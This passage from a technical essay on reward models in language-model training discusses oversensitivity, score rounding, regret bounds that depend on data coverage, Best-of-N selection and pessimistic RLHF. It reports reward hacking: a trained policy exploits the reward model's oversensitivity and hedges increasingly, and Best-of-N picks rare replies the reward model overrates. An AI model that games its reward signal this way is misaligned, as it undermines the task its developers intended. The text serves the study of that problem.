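A reward model will almost never give two replies the same score, even if people regard them as equal. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026). In one of their examples, the prompt is a request for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gives −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, although both won titles that year. It gives −18.8 to Jack Sock, who did not win a title, which places him above Farah.

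Viswanathan and colleagues measure discriminative ability and specificity. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better reply scores more than a tolerance ε above a worse one, and specificity is the chance that two equally good replies score within ε of each other. The usual benchmarks mostly test discriminative ability.

To reduce oversensitivity, they round the scores. They run the reward model four times on each reply, with a small random part of the network switched off each time, and use the variation to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then group replies whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount, and replace each score with the rank of its group. In the results below, this amount is 10% of the spread of scores for a prompt.

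| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Rounded | Specificity, raw | Rounded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Rounding raised specificity for all four models, but it considerably lowered the scores of some of them on a stricter test, which requires every good reply to beat every bad one. Skywork V1 fell from 99.0% to 74.5% and GRM from 83.3% to 35.3%.

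The placement of the rounding thresholds matters a great deal. In the simplest version of the theory, replies fall into levels of quality, and each score equals the level plus an error of less than half a level. Thresholds halfway between levels remove oversensitivity without losing any real difference. But a threshold in the middle of a level separates half of the equally good pairs. Raw scores with a tolerance of 0.3 levels would do better.

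Viswanathan and colleagues argue that oversensitivity does more harm than ordinary noise because a policy can learn to exploit it. They trained a reward model on comparisons, 20% of which favored hedging words such as "possibly", while the rest favored following instructions. A language model trained on the raw scores hedged more and more, and eventually followed instructions less well. Training on rounded scores largely prevented this.

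Viswanathan and colleagues compared raw and rounded scores from the four existing reward models in 24 settings. Rounding improved the trained language model by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and they count no significant losses. However, they did only three runs per setting. In one setting, with Skywork V2 on maths problems, the average fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with rounding because one run failed badly. This doesn't count as a significant loss only because the failed run also made the spread very large. They also tested just one language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

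### Small average error and large regret

The interval methods bound regret because they limit the error on every state-action pair. A trained reward model usually has a much weaker assurance, that its average error is small on data like its training data. The error can still be large on pairs that are rare in that data, and a policy may visit those pairs often.

A bound on regret is still possible if it takes account of this mismatch. Let μ(s,a) be the share of the training data that concerns a pair, and e the root-mean-square error of the reward model over that data. Let d(s,a) be the share of its time that a policy f spends on the pair, which is (1−γ) · f(s,a). Define the policy's coverage coefficient as

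C_f = Σ_{s,a} d(s,a)² / μ(s,a)

It equals 1 if the policy uses every pair in proportion to the training data, and grows as the policy relies on rarer pairs. If f is the best policy according to the reward model and g is the truly best policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

true regret ≤ e · (√C_f + √C_g) / (1−γ)

When both coefficients are 1, this bound has the same form as the bound of 2ε/(1−γ) for a respondent with tolerance ε. Otherwise it can be far looser. Suppose only 1% of the training data concerns B, and the reward model is exactly right about A but gives B a reward of 0.45 instead of 0.6. The root-mean-square error e is then 0.015. Treating e as a tolerance would give a regret bound of 0.3, but the system always takes A and the true regret is 1. The coefficient for always taking B is 100, so the correct bound is about 1.65.

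Better algorithms cannot remove this dependence on coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study a language model that produces candidate replies to a prompt and a reward model that helps choose among them. They measure the reward model's error over replies that the language model itself produces. For any method of choosing, and any coefficient C of at least 16 that some policy attains, they prove that there is a true reward function and a reward model with root-mean-square error e for which regret is at least

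¼ · e · √C

With e = 0.01 and C = 10,000, this is 0.25. The result is for the worst case, so a particular reward model may do much better.

Best-of-N, a common method, draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. If the language model gives a certain reply once in 10,000 attempts, the reward model can overrate it by one unit without e rising above 0.01. The chance that the sample contains this reply rises from about 1% when N is 100 to about 63% when N is 10,000. In tests by Huang and colleagues on school maths problems, accuracy first rose with N and then fell. They propose a method that limits how far the choice can depart from what the language model would normally write, and prove that its performance doesn't deteriorate in this way.

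More labels of the same kind may not help either. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people compare options with logistic errors. The fitted reward function then converges to the true one, if each error is weighted by how much information the data contains about it. But in some problems, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward earns on average at least 0.1 less than the best policy, however large the data set.

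For example, suppose we add a third action worth 0.4 to the two-action example, and the data compares it with B only once. With κ = 10, the third action wins that comparison 12% of the time, despite being worse than B. The best fit then puts it as far above B as the model permits, so the system always takes it and the true regret is 2. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.24, even after a million comparisons of A and B.

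Zhu and colleagues address this by scoring each policy at its lowest plausible value given the data, so that one lucky comparison is not enough to get a policy chosen. They prove that regret then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n comparisons, if the data covers the good options well enough. The method is close to the maximin criterion and similarly cautious. If B is rare in the data, the system may keep taking A simply because its estimate of A's value is less uncertain.

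The error e in these results is also measured against the true reward, which nobody has. Developers can only test a reward model on more human labels. If all the raters undervalue B in the same way, the model can match their labels perfectly and still be wrong by 0.15.

### Adding bound queries to a reward model

None of the systems described so far combines explicit bound queries, a model of human imprecision and a learned reward network, although another system may. Boutilier's system asks bound queries and includes error rates for the answers, but has no reward network. Afsharrad and colleagues train a network and model imprecise raters, but never show the raters a threshold. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues train a network and simulate people with a tolerance, but ask only for comparisons.

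The network could learn from answers to bound queries without much difficulty, by maximising the same logistic likelihood as before with its own output in place of r. This is the ordered logit model with a known threshold. Since b is a stated number, a few such answers would tie the network's output to a definite scale, which ratings alone cannot do. They would also help distinguish a strict rater from a low reward, unless the rater's strictness affects the answers to bound queries too.

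The choice of queries could also address coverage. The current-solution rule selects queries about pairs that the current policy or its strongest competitor uses heavily, so adding the answers to the training data would make those pairs more common in it. If B's share of the data rose from 1% to 25%, for example, the coefficient for always B would fall from 100 to 4, and its contribution to the regret bound would be a fifth as large for the same e. But e might well rise too, because the new answers would mostly concern thresholds close to the true reward, where people are least reliable.
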